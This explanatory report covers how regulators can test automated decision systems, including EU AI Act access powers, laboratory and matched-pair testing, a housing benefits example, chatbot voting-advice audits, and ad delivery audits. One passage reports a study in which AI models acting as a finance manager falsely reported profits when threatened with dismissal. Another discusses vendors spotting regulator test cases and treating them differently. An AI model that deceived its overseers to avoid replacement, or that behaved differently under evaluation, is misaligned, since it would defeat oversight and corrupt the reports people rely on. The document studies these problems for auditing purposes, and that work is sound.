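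The deployer also has to keep test claims separate from real ones, usually by labelling them. Otherwise, the office might pay rent for people who do not exist, and the vendor might later train the system on their claims. But the vendor can identify the test cases from the labels, or simply from the regulator's login. It could then send them to a different version of the system, or record them and correct the system's results for only those cases.

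The EU's most detailed rules on this problem concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it may ask for, including an API, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the computers that host it. The access can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed so that a slow connection does not delay testing.

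The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it much harder for the company to learn the test cases. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It does not apply to ordinary benefits or hiring systems, but an authority negotiating access to one could use similar terms.

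### A copy in the regulator's laboratory

The regulator can run the software on its own computers, so that the vendor takes no part in the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency rather than a regulator, tests face recognition algorithms this way. Each developer builds its algorithm to an interface that NIST specifies and submits it as a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs the program on photographs that it withholds from developers and publishes the error rates.

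NIST runs every algorithm on the same photographs, so it can compare competing products directly. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people far more often in some demographic groups than in others, and the rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. A few dozen covert tests at an airport gate would have been too few to measure these differences.

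The developer still decides what to submit, so the submitted copy may differ from the one in use. NIST reported that the prototypes it tested were not necessarily available as finished products. A regulator with legal powers can reduce this problem by collecting the copy from the deployer's own servers, or by checking that the submitted and deployed copies have the same digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file does. A fingerprint of the program does not cover settings stored elsewhere, so if the housing office sets its own rejection threshold, the regulator needs that number too.

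Face recognition software is well suited to laboratory testing because it needs only images. A benefits system, by contrast, may query a tax database, a population register and a fraud list before deciding. The regulator would have to build stand-ins for all of them, and the more it builds, the less certain it can be that the copy behaves like the original. NIST's approach therefore works best for a self-contained part of the system, such as the scoring model, and it doesn't test the clerk's part in the process.

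### A test bank that the deployer runs

Sometimes hundreds of offices use the same product, each with its own settings. A regulator could hardly visit them all, but it can write one set of test scenarios with reference answers and require every office to run them and report the decisions. US hospitals already check their prescribing software in a similar way, using invented patients. Running the scenarios in each office tests the product with that office's thresholds, databases and local rules. If two cities bought the same housing system and only one lowered its rejection threshold, a test of the vendor's standard copy would miss the difference.

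The regulator's main cost is writing test cases and replacing those that have become known. Each deployer pays for its own staff time and for a test environment that stays close to the live system.

When the deployer's own staff enter the regulator's cases, the test is easiest to interfere with, because the deployer controls it from the moment the cases arrive. An employee who sees a wrong answer could correct it by hand, or change a setting and try again. The regulator can make this harder by drawing different cases for each office, allowing little time, and asking for the system's logs along with the answers. An inspector could also watch the test at a sample of offices. But even an honest clerk may enter an obvious test case more carefully than a real claim late in a busy day.

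### The order of steps in the EU AI Act

The AI Act allows several kinds of body to get a system tested, but most of them have to start with documents. In the housing example, an equality body, which is a public authority that enforces discrimination law, might suspect that the system disadvantages women because more women than men work irregular hours. It would rely on Article 77, which covers authorities that protect fundamental rights.

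The equality body first requests the vendor's file. The text before the 2026 amendments, which the European Commission's *Article 77* still displays, let the body demand the documents directly. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, it asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the vendor or deployer if necessary. If the documents do not settle whether anyone has broken the law, Article 77(3) lets the equality body make a reasoned request for technical testing. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a "reasonable time" and closely involve the equality body.

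Article 77 does not specify who writes the test scenarios or which channel they go through, and it sets no deadline in days. An equality body that wants the test to include claims from women on shift work would be wise to attach them to its request.

The market surveillance authority's own access comes mainly from Article 74. Where the authority's task requires it, the vendor must give it full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, if appropriate through an API. This API is for inspecting data, not for submitting new claims. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance, and only after testing and other checks based on the vendor's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not spell out a right to send cases to the live system, so if the vendor resisted, the authority would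 probably have to rely on its general powers of inspection.

The 2026 amendments are more explicit about the powers of the Commission's AI Office, which may order companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. If the housing vendor built its system on another company's model, the national authority would remain in charge.

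For an outside assessor (a notified body), the European Commission's *Annex VII*, in its wording from before the 2026 amendments, sets out this sequence:

1. The assessor examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, the data.
2. It may require the vendor to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
3. If the vendor's tests do not satisfy it, point 4.4 obliges the assessor to carry out adequate tests itself.
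4. Only after all other reasonable means have failed can it get access to the model and its parameters.

After approving a system, the assessor may also run further tests during its periodic audits. This is a fairly strong duty to test, but it would not help the housing claimants, because vendors of benefits systems normally assess their own systems.

Starting with documents gives the vendor's file a lot of influence over whether a test ever takes place, though there are reasonable arguments for it: documents are easy to request, they may answer the question, and vendors have legitimate trade secrets to protect. A file with no figures on shift workers is plainly insufficient, but one that reports excellent overall accuracy is harder to challenge, because the equality body has to explain what is missing before it has seen a single wrong decision. GAO did not have to do this and could send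 in its applicants before it had finished reading the documents.

Article 92 is less strict about when the Commission can test general-purpose models. To check compliance, the Commission must first find the company's information insufficient. It can skip that step when it investigates systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

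### When the rules start to apply

The amendments come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that simplified parts of the AI Act. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority that tests such a system can hold it to few AI Act requirements, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

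Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A housing system that a city buys in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before it has to comply. An employer's hiring software from the same year has no such deadline, so the vendor could keep it outside the Act indefinitely by avoiding significant design changes.

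### Testing by agreement in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers, offers a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing. A firm that wants to use an AI system with real customers applies to the FCA, which works with the firm on how to test and monitor the system. The FCA has separate powers to demand information from firms.

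Cooperation can reveal problems that a firm would be unlikely to tell an inspector about. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) report that some firms struggle to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, or to decide how large a gap between groups of customers is acceptable. A regulator has to answer the same questions before it can mark a test as passed or failed. The FCA also shares some of what it learns from AI Live Testing with firms outside the scheme. Some of the examples of good and poor practice in its *AI in financial services* (2026) came from those tests.

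But the firm decides whether to apply to the scheme and which system to bring, so a firm that suspects its credit model harms customers has little reason to submit it. The scheme is therefore better suited to developing test methods than to catching firms that would rather not know the result. To catch those firms, the regulator needs a way to submit test cases that the firm cannot refuse or does not notice.

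## Writing test cases with a known right answer

A regulator that submits test cases to a system must decide which of the resulting decisions are wrong. It cannot simply adopt the vendor's definition of a correct decision, which may itself be in dispute, or the office's past decisions, which contain mistakes. Once it has set its reference answers, it also has to keep to them. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes Sunnyvale, California, which won national praise in the 1990s for measuring its departments' performance. When its performance index dropped, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it abandoned the overall measure.

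The right answer to a test case can come from a legal rule that fixes the outcome, from experts who agree, or from officials who decide a random share of real cases without the software. If none of these gives a single right answer, the regulator can still compare the system's decisions in two related cases.

### When a legal rule fixes the outcome

In the housing example, the income test is simple arithmetic. If m₁ to m₆ are a single tenant's earnings in the past six months, and her rent is the one to which the €1,400 limit applies, she qualifies on income when

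(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅ + m₆) ÷ 6 ≤ €1,400

Anyone can check the calculation, so a vendor that disputes a failed test has to dispute the law or the facts of the case. The tester also has to specify whether a reference answer applies to a provisional approval or to the final decision. For example, GAO's fictitious applicants got some of their insurance before their documents were due.

Real statutes often leave questions open, such as whether a travel allowance counts as income, or whether "the past six months" ends on the day of the claim or at the end of the previous month. A tester can usually avoid such questions by leaving out allowances and setting the claimant's average income well above or below the limit. Having two lawyers work out each answer separately also helps. If they disagree, the regulator should rewrite or drop the case, unless official guidance settles the point. But this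 leaves mostly easy cases in the test, so a system that passes them all may still mishandle a claim that depends on a disputed word.

### When experts agree: hospital prescribing software

Doctors and pharmacists agree that many prescriptions are dangerous, even though no statute lists them all. The Leapfrog Group (2010) used that agreement to test whether the software in which hospital doctors enter prescriptions warns them before they order something harmful. Large US purchasers of health care use the group to press hospitals to become safer.

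In the original version of the test, each adult hospital received 10 invented patients and 50 medication orders, most of them dangerous. Staff entered the orders into their own system and recorded any warnings. The dangerous orders included a tenfold overdose of methotrexate, a drug that is toxic in excess, and penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Between June 2008 and January 2010, 214 hospitals took the test, and ten of them took both the adult and children's versions.

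| Test | Hospitals | Orders processed | Orders without an appropriate warning | Potentially fatal orders | Potentially fatal orders without an appropriate warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 187 | 8,716 | 52% | 311 | 32.8% |
| Children | 37 | 1,731 | 42.1% | 62 | 33.9% |

Nearly all the hospitals did better when they adjusted their systems and repeated the test. Some of that gain may have been specific to the drugs in the test.

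The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) requires a hospital's software to warn of at least 60 per cent of the serious errors in the test. Doctors and other prescribers must also enter at least 85 per cent of inpatient medication orders through the software, which cannot check paper orders. In the early tests, more than fifteen years ago, the software at adult hospitals gave appropriate warnings for 48 per cent of orders overall. That would have fallen short of the 60 per cent mark, although Leapfrog has since revised the test. The pass mark is a policy choice, separate from the reference answers. Experts consider all the orders with serious errors dangerous, but a hospital can pass even if its software misses two in five of them.

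Some of the orders would be dangerous for anyone, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin. Others are dangerous only for a particular patient, such as certain beta-blockers for someone with asthma, so the software has to check the order against the patient's record. The test also includes drug combinations whose risk is too low to warrant a warning. Without these combinations, a hospital could get full marks by setting its software to warn about everything, and doctors learn to ignore constant warnings.

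The hospital's staff report the results themselves, so Leapfrog also checks their reporting by including orders that should not generate any warning. If staff report warnings for these orders, Leapfrog publishes the result as an "Incomplete Evaluation" and makes the hospital wait 120 days before retaking the test. A benefits regulator could similarly include claims that any correct system would reject without comment, and check whether the office reports anything else.

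Answers set by experts need to be kept up to date. For 2025, the test's developers updated the orders to reflect new clinical guidelines and to deal with drugs that hospitals often reported not stocking. They also added a response option for hospitals where pharmacists routinely monitor patients on certain drugs, because such a hospital may be protecting its patients without an automatic warning. The test still measures only whether the software warns the doctor, not whether the doctor then changes the prescription.

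### When people decide a random share of cases

Engstrom and Ho propose getting reference answers from real cases, a method they call prospective benchmarking. When a public agency introduces an AI tool, it sets aside a random sample of new cases for officials to decide as they did before, without the tool. In the housing office, every incoming claim might have a one-in-twenty chance of going to a caseworker who never sees the software's recommendation. If the office also runs the software on those claims without acting on the result, it can compare the two decisions claim by claim.

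The selection has to be random. Engstrom and Ho criticise how the US Social Security Administration evaluated a new way of grouping similar cases. The agency compared branches that volunteered for the method with branches that refused it. The volunteers may have had better managers, and the agency would then be crediting the new method with the managers' work.

The sample also has to consist of new cases, because claimants and circumstances change, and a model that did well on old claims may do worse on this year's. The sample can also show whether human review works. Suppose caseworkers reject 12 per cent of claims when they decide alone and 20 per cent when they see the software's recommendation. If the claims are otherwise alike, the recommendation is probably changing their decisions. When a contractor supplies the software and keeps the technical details secret, the agency can use the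 sample to hold the contractor to a standard of performance.

Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the President could require such samples, or that courts could strike down tools that agencies adopted without them. They do not expect agencies to volunteer, since an agency has little incentive to discover that its AI has gone wrong.

This standard records what officials would have done, which may not be what the law requires. If the housing office's caseworkers also distrust irregular pay, they and the software will wrongly reject the same claims. The regulator can reduce this problem by having lawyers apply the statute to some of the reserved claims, including ones on which the software and the caseworker agreed. A random sample will also contain few claims of any rare kind, but someone writing test cases can include as many as she likes.

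### When only the comparison has a right answer

Sometimes nobody can state the right award in either of two cases, but everyone agrees on how the awards should compare. Suppose a hardship fund sets its payments partly by judgment. Experts might argue for a long time over whether a particular family should get €300 or €400. They would still agree that if the same family has higher medical costs and nothing else changes, the fund must not pay it less:

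if need(B) ≥ need(A), and A and B are otherwise identical, then award(B) ≥ award(A)

Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and testing with it metamorphic testing. The tester submits a case, changes it in a known way, submits it again and checks whether the two results obey the relation. If they don't, at least one result is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

Tax software suits this method because working out a correct tax bill can take a specialist a long time. US federal law, for example, gives blind taxpayers a larger standard deduction. If a tester takes a return that claims the standard deduction and ticks only the box for blindness, the tax due must not go up. A program can generate thousands of these pairs of returns without anyone calculating the correct tax for any of them.

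The expected relation between test results has to come from the law, because common sense can mislead. For some low-paid workers in the US, higher wages reduce the tax bill, because the earned income tax credit at first grows with earnings. A tester who assumed that higher wages never reduce a tax bill would report correct software as faulty.

A matched pair is the simplest kind of metamorphic test. It consists of two scenarios that are identical except for one feature, and usually the system must make the same decision in both. The field experiments with job applications use matched pairs. The housing regulator could use a pair of claims with the same average income, one from steady pay and one from changing shifts.

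The hard part of writing a pair of scenarios is changing only one thing between them. A first name chosen to signal ethnicity may also suggest an age or a social class, so a careful tester uses several names for each group. Comparing the two results also won't reveal an error that affects both scenarios equally, such as wrongly rejecting both claimants.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used this approach on three AI language models. They gave each model a passage stating a political party's official position on an issue and asked what that position was. They then replaced the party's real name with a label such as "Party A", or asked for the answer in English while the passage stayed in German or Dutch. Neither change should affect the quality of the answer, but both affected the models' performance. The researchers attribute this to interference between what the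 models had already learned about the parties and the information in the passage.

### Five scenarios for the housing office

A useful set of cases combines fixed answers with relations between answers. In the scenarios below, each claimant is a single tenant who pays the rent to which the €1,400 limit applies and meets every other condition. We also assume that the office must request missing papers before it decides, and that the income limit rises with household size.

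| Scenario | Inputs | Reference answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady pay | €1,200 every month | Approve | The system uses the wrong limit, or the tester made a mistake in the claim |
| 2. Uneven pay | €600 and €1,800 in alternate months, with €1,800 in the latest | Approve (average €1,200) | Uneven pay or a single high month counts against the claimant |
| 3. Recent drop in pay | €1,620 for five months, then €600 | Reject (average €1,450) | The system looks at the latest payslip instead of the six-month average |
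| 4. Missing payslip | As in scenario 2, but without the third payslip | Request the payslip | The system guesses the missing amount, or rejects claims because they are incomplete |
| 5. New baby | As in scenario 1, plus a child | No worse than the decision in scenario 1 | A larger household counts against the claimant |

The steady-pay and uneven-pay claims form a matched pair. Without the steady-pay claim, the regulator could not tell whether the system rejected the shift worker because of her uneven pay or because it rejects everyone. The claim with the recent drop in pay would catch a system that approves everyone. The regulator doesn't have to look up the income limit for a household of two to use the claim with the new baby, but it will learn something from that claim only if the system approves the same tenant without the child.

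The results are more informative together than one at a time. Suppose the system approves the steady earner, rejects the uneven one and approves the tenant whose pay has just dropped. A simpler explanation than bias against shift workers is that the system reads only the latest payslip. That payslip shows €1,800 in the second scenario and €600 in the third, so the system would get both wrong.

The regulator can check this by reversing the order of the months in the uneven claim, so that it ends on €600. The average is unchanged, so the correct decision is too. If the system now approves the claim, it is giving too much weight to recent pay. If it rejects the claim again and correctly rejects the tenant with the recent drop, the latest payslip cannot fully explain the rejections, and the regulator has more reason to suspect uneven pay itself. This test does not show whether the vendor's target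 of saving staff time caused the rejections.

The missing-payslip claim is easy to forget because its right answer is neither yes nor no. Peters and colleagues tested similar cases by removing the evidence, making it vague or adding a passage that contradicted it, and they expected the model to acknowledge the problem. In the German part of the study, the three models met the researchers' standards 97 per cent of the time when the evidence was clear, 86 per cent when it was missing and 80 per cent when it was contradictory. A regulator that submitted only complete files would miss errors of this kind.

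These models answered in free text, so the researchers could not compare each answer with a "yes" or "no". They had three other models answer factual questions about each reply, such as whether it expressed doubt, and used the majority answer. They then applied a rule to decide whether expressing doubt was correct in that case. The housing regulator could score decision letters the same way, counting a request for more evidence as correct when a payslip is missing and as an error when the file is complete.

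### The Dutch test of voting advice

Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority used invented voters to test chatbots' voting advice. The same method would work on a system that makes decisions about people, although these chatbots only recommended parties.

The authority built its voter profiles from established Dutch voting aids and represented centrist parties evenly, according to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties.

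The reference answers came from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that compare a user's views on a list of issues with the parties' positions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reported that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent. The two parties were the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, which came first in about 30 and 25 per cent of cases respectively, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never put certain smaller parties first, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

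If the profiles were spread evenly across 15 parties, any two parties should come first in about 2 ÷ 15, or 13 per cent, of cases. The chatbots chose the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA more than four times as often. That also exceeds the two parties' combined 36 per cent of the vote in polls, according to The Star's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). This is strong evidence of a skew because it doesn't depend on every profile having an undisputed answer. Two voting aids might well disagree about which party best suits a particular voter, but such disagreements could hardly account for a gap this large.

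The authority also tried inputs with an answer that is very hard to dispute. It gave the chatbots the campaign platform of a smaller party, for which the best match is surely the party that wrote it. The Star reports that in some cases the chatbots still recommended one of the two big parties.

The test could not establish the cause. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for a voter's side of the political spectrum. That would explain why the chatbots recommended the two large parties, but they also recommended JA21, a fairly young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

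### How far an answer is from the right one

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, ran a similar test in Germany with 6,022 real voters from a survey taken after the 2025 election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much the person cared about each issue. For the reference answer, they used ratings of the parties' positions by political experts and calculated how well each party fitted each voter:

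fit of party j = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃|x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, from 1 to 11, z is the party's position on the same scale, and w is how important the issue is to the voter, from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores zero, and the party with the score closest to zero is the best match.

Suppose a voter has positions 8, 3 and 2, with weights 3, 5 and 4. A party at 7, 4 and 3 scores −(3 + 5 + 4) = −12, and a party at 9, 3 and 4 scores −(3 + 0 + 8) = −11. The second party is the right answer by one point. A chatbot that recommends the first makes a much smaller error than one that recommends a party scoring −60. Atkinson and Saproza therefore also measured how much worse the recommended party's score was than the best available one. A regulator could do the same with any system that sets an amount, by recording how many euros each award differs from the correct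 amount.

Gemini's recommendation matched the reference answer for just under 70 per cent of the voters. For a slim majority, the recommended party was a better fit on the three issues than the party they had voted for. But the match rate alone doesn't show that Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the expert-based calculation did, and hardly ever suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

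### What invented cases leave out

Invented claims are simpler than real ones because the tester leaves out complications she doesn't think of, such as a payslip photographed in bad light or two wage payments arriving in the same month. A system may handle her claims correctly and still fail on real ones. It may also reject an invented claim for a good reason that she overlooked.

A missing detail excuses a rejection only if it could lawfully change the decision. A vendor that defends the rejection of a complete and valid claim should therefore be able to name the missing fact and the rule that makes it relevant. If the vendor can do so, the regulator should correct the test case; otherwise, it should count the rejection as a failure, however simple the claimant's circumstances are. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a system that handles simple claims correctly may still mishandle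 complicated ones.

Testers can also include details that ought to make no difference. Allergies are no longer one of the test's categories, but the Leapfrog Group kept them in its invented patients' records for 2025 because real records usually contain them. Testers can also easily leave out basic details. The 2025 patient sheets lacked dates of birth, so hospital staff had to work them out from the patients' ages, and Leapfrog supplied a calculator to help.

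A more thorough solution is to start from a real claim that the office has closed, replace everything that identifies the person, and then change the feature under test. The test case then keeps the real claim's bad photographs and odd payment dates. This takes more work than it might seem, because a new monthly wage has to appear on the payslip, the bank statement and any tax record the system checks, or the system may react to the contradiction rather than to the new wage.

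Matched pairs also give some protection against missing details. If a detail is missing from both claims, its absence alone cannot explain why the system approved one and rejected the other. The detail could still matter in combination with the feature under test. For example, the system might accept uneven pay whenever a letter from the employer explains it, and most real shift workers might send one. The regulator could check for this by adding the letter to both claims.

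Test cases based on real people can also lack detail. Atkinson and Saproza's voters were real, but Gemini received only three opinions from each voter and how much the voter cared about each one. Gemini still favoured some parties and neglected others. That makes it less likely that the Dutch authority's invented profiles caused the skew it found, although the country, the parties and the questions were different.

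The random share of claims that caseworkers decide by hand is the best source of details that no tester would think of, since those files contain whatever claimants sent. If the housing software does well on invented claims but its decisions often differ from the caseworkers' on the claims reserved for them, the regulator can read the files where the decisions differ, find out what they have in common and include it in the next set of test cases.

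## Test cases that reveal a harmful objective

If a system's wrong decisions regularly save its operator time or money, the cause may be its proxy objective. Measuring accuracy may not show whether it is, because a system can predict its proxy very well and still harm people.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they apply these algorithms to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. It compared the algorithm's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its extra-care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

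The vendor had built the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
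| Average cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

In symbols, where R is the score and E the average among patients who have that score:

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, white], but E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, white]

The two lines diverge because Black patients had $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and lower trust in doctors. An algorithm that correctly predicts these lower costs will understate how ill Black patients are.

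An ordinary check would have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, and it too measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Choosing a closer measure of need had a smaller effect when they tried it, although Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the whole increase to that choice. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group under a new model trained to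 predict costs, and 26.7 per cent under one trained to predict chronic illness. A closer measure would therefore help a great deal but probably wouldn't close the gap.

Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that used only the scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues found all this in records, without submitting any test cases. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and they knew what later happened to the patients, which is information few outsiders get. A tester with black-box access could easily have cleared the algorithm, because it did not use race as an input and would have given identical scores to a matched pair of patients who differed only in race.

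A more revealing pair of test patients would have had the same illnesses but different medical bills. The algorithm used past costs as an input, so the patient with lower bills would presumably have scored lower. This would show that the score follows spending rather than illness. The tester would still need records to learn that Black patients more often have the lower bills.

### From the operator's gain to a test case

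The pair of patients with different bills works because it varies the thing that the system was built to track, while the legitimate reason for a decision stays the same. A regulator can design such cases for other systems in five steps:

1. List what the operator gains from, such as lower staff costs, more clicks or smaller payments.
2. Find the cases in which that gain and the legal duty pull apart.
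3. Build test cases on both sides of that line.
4. Hold entitlement fixed and vary only the gain.
5. See whether the decisions follow the gain.

The vendor's file, the purchase contract and even sales brochures can help testers list the gains. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every important audit should name the proxies a system uses and establish who benefits. They also warn that an office can cut its own costs by shifting work onto applicants, for instance by making them supply more documents or appeal more often. A tester who looked only at the office's budget would not notice this extra work.

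Auditors need test cases in which a system gains by following the rules as much as they need cases in which it gains by breaking them. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers had four AI language models act as a company's finance manager and warned each one that continued losses would lead to its dismissal. All four reported the results correctly for two profitable years, but each sometimes reported a fake profit in the three loss-making years that followed. The researchers needed the loss-making years to detect the false reports, and the profitable years to rule out that the models were simply bad at accounts.

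### Two tenants with the same entitlement

In the housing example, saving staff time conflicts with the law mainly for valid claims that take a long time to check. Quick claims take little staff time to approve, and the office has to reject invalid ones anyway.

Suppose two single tenants both earn €1,200 every month, €200 below the income limit, and meet every other condition. The first has one employer, and a caseworker can confirm her income in ten minutes. The second has three part-time jobs that pay €400 each, so the caseworker must check 18 payslips, which takes an hour. The law entitles both to support. If the system approves the first tenant and rejects the second, its error benefits the office, which avoids the longer check.

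These tenants have perfectly steady pay. The regulator can therefore combine them with two shift workers to separate the effect of checking time from the effect of uneven pay:

| Claim (average income €1,200 a month) | Time to check | Expected if the system avoids slow claims | Expected if it penalises uneven pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. €1,200 every month from one employer | 10 minutes | Approve | Approve |
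| B. €400 every month from each of three employers | 1 hour | Reject | Approve |
| C. €600 and €1,800 in alternate months, with payslips | 1 hour | Reject | Reject |
| D. As C, plus a tax office statement confirming the total | 10 minutes | Approve | Reject |

The correct decision is to approve all four. A regulator that submitted only A and C could not tell the two kinds of fault apart, because their results differ only on B and D. The checking times should come from the office's own records or from caseworkers who time their checks, because a tester may guess wrongly about which claims are slow to check.

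The regulator can then vary the gain in smaller steps. It could attribute the same €1,200 to one employer, then two, and so on up to six. If approvals become rarer with each added employer, that is stronger evidence than a single odd result that checking time explains the decisions. The regulator could test for a different objective, such as saving money, by keeping the checking time constant and changing the amount of support at stake.

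### Other explanations for the same result

A rejection of the tenant with three jobs is wrong whatever caused it. Before the regulator calls it harmful optimisation, though, it has to rule out more ordinary causes:

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The software misreads payslips or adds up several incomes incorrectly | Submit the same figures as typed data |
| A lawful rule applies, such as an extra fraud check for people with several jobs | Ask the office to name the rule and show that it permits rejection |
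| A clerk rejected the claim, and not the software | Compare the software's recommendation with the final letter |
| The system reacts to having several employers, whatever the checking time | Make other claims slow in different ways, such as with handwritten payslips or a contract in a foreign language |
| The vendor trained the system on few such claims, so it handles them badly | Submit slow claims that are invalid and see whether the system wrongly approves some |
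| Chance | Repeat the test with new names, addresses and amounts |

Testing invalid claims shows whether the system errs in both directions. If the regulator raises the average income in all four claims to €1,500, the correct decision is to reject them. A system that merely handles complicated claims badly should wrongly approve some of these. If it never does, but often rejects the valid ones, all its errors reduce the office's workload. This isn't conclusive evidence of a harmful objective, because the vendor may have set the system to reject uncertain cases. The regulator would then want to know why the vendor didn't have the system refer those cases to a caseworker.

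The most direct way to find out whether the vendor's target caused the rejections is to change only the target. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they used the same patients to train one model to predict costs and another to predict illness. A regulator with a copy of the housing software could require the vendor to retune it without the staff-time target and then resubmit the four claims. If the system now approves B and C, the target was very likely responsible. If the vendor can't or won't produce such a version, the regulator can at least compare the test results with the tuning target in the vendor's file.

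### Ads that drift towards one group

Some systems make thousands of small decisions and adjust them as people respond, so their objective becomes visible only over hours or days. On Facebook and Instagram, their owner Meta holds an automatic auction each time it can show someone an ad, and ranks the competing ads by this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

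Meta gains from showing ads to people who are likely to click. That may be harmless for shoe ads, but for job and housing ads it can conflict with discrimination law. If women have clicked on similar job ads less often, the system may show them fewer, even though the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested Facebook's ad delivery system by buying ads. They gave different job ads the same target audience, so that any difference in who saw them would come from the delivery system. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75 per cent Black. They also found skewed delivery for housing ads, and showed that an ad's content and budget both contributed to the skew.

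These results describe the Facebook of 2019. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Meta introduced a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an ad is running to bring its audience closer to the mix of people who were eligible to see it. The settlement measures the remaining gap as follows, with shares counted in impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears:

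variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the new system from outside. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without that label. Meta can reject undeclared housing ads, so they advertised other things, including golf, hair products, universities and insurance. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure delivery by race and half to measure delivery by gender.

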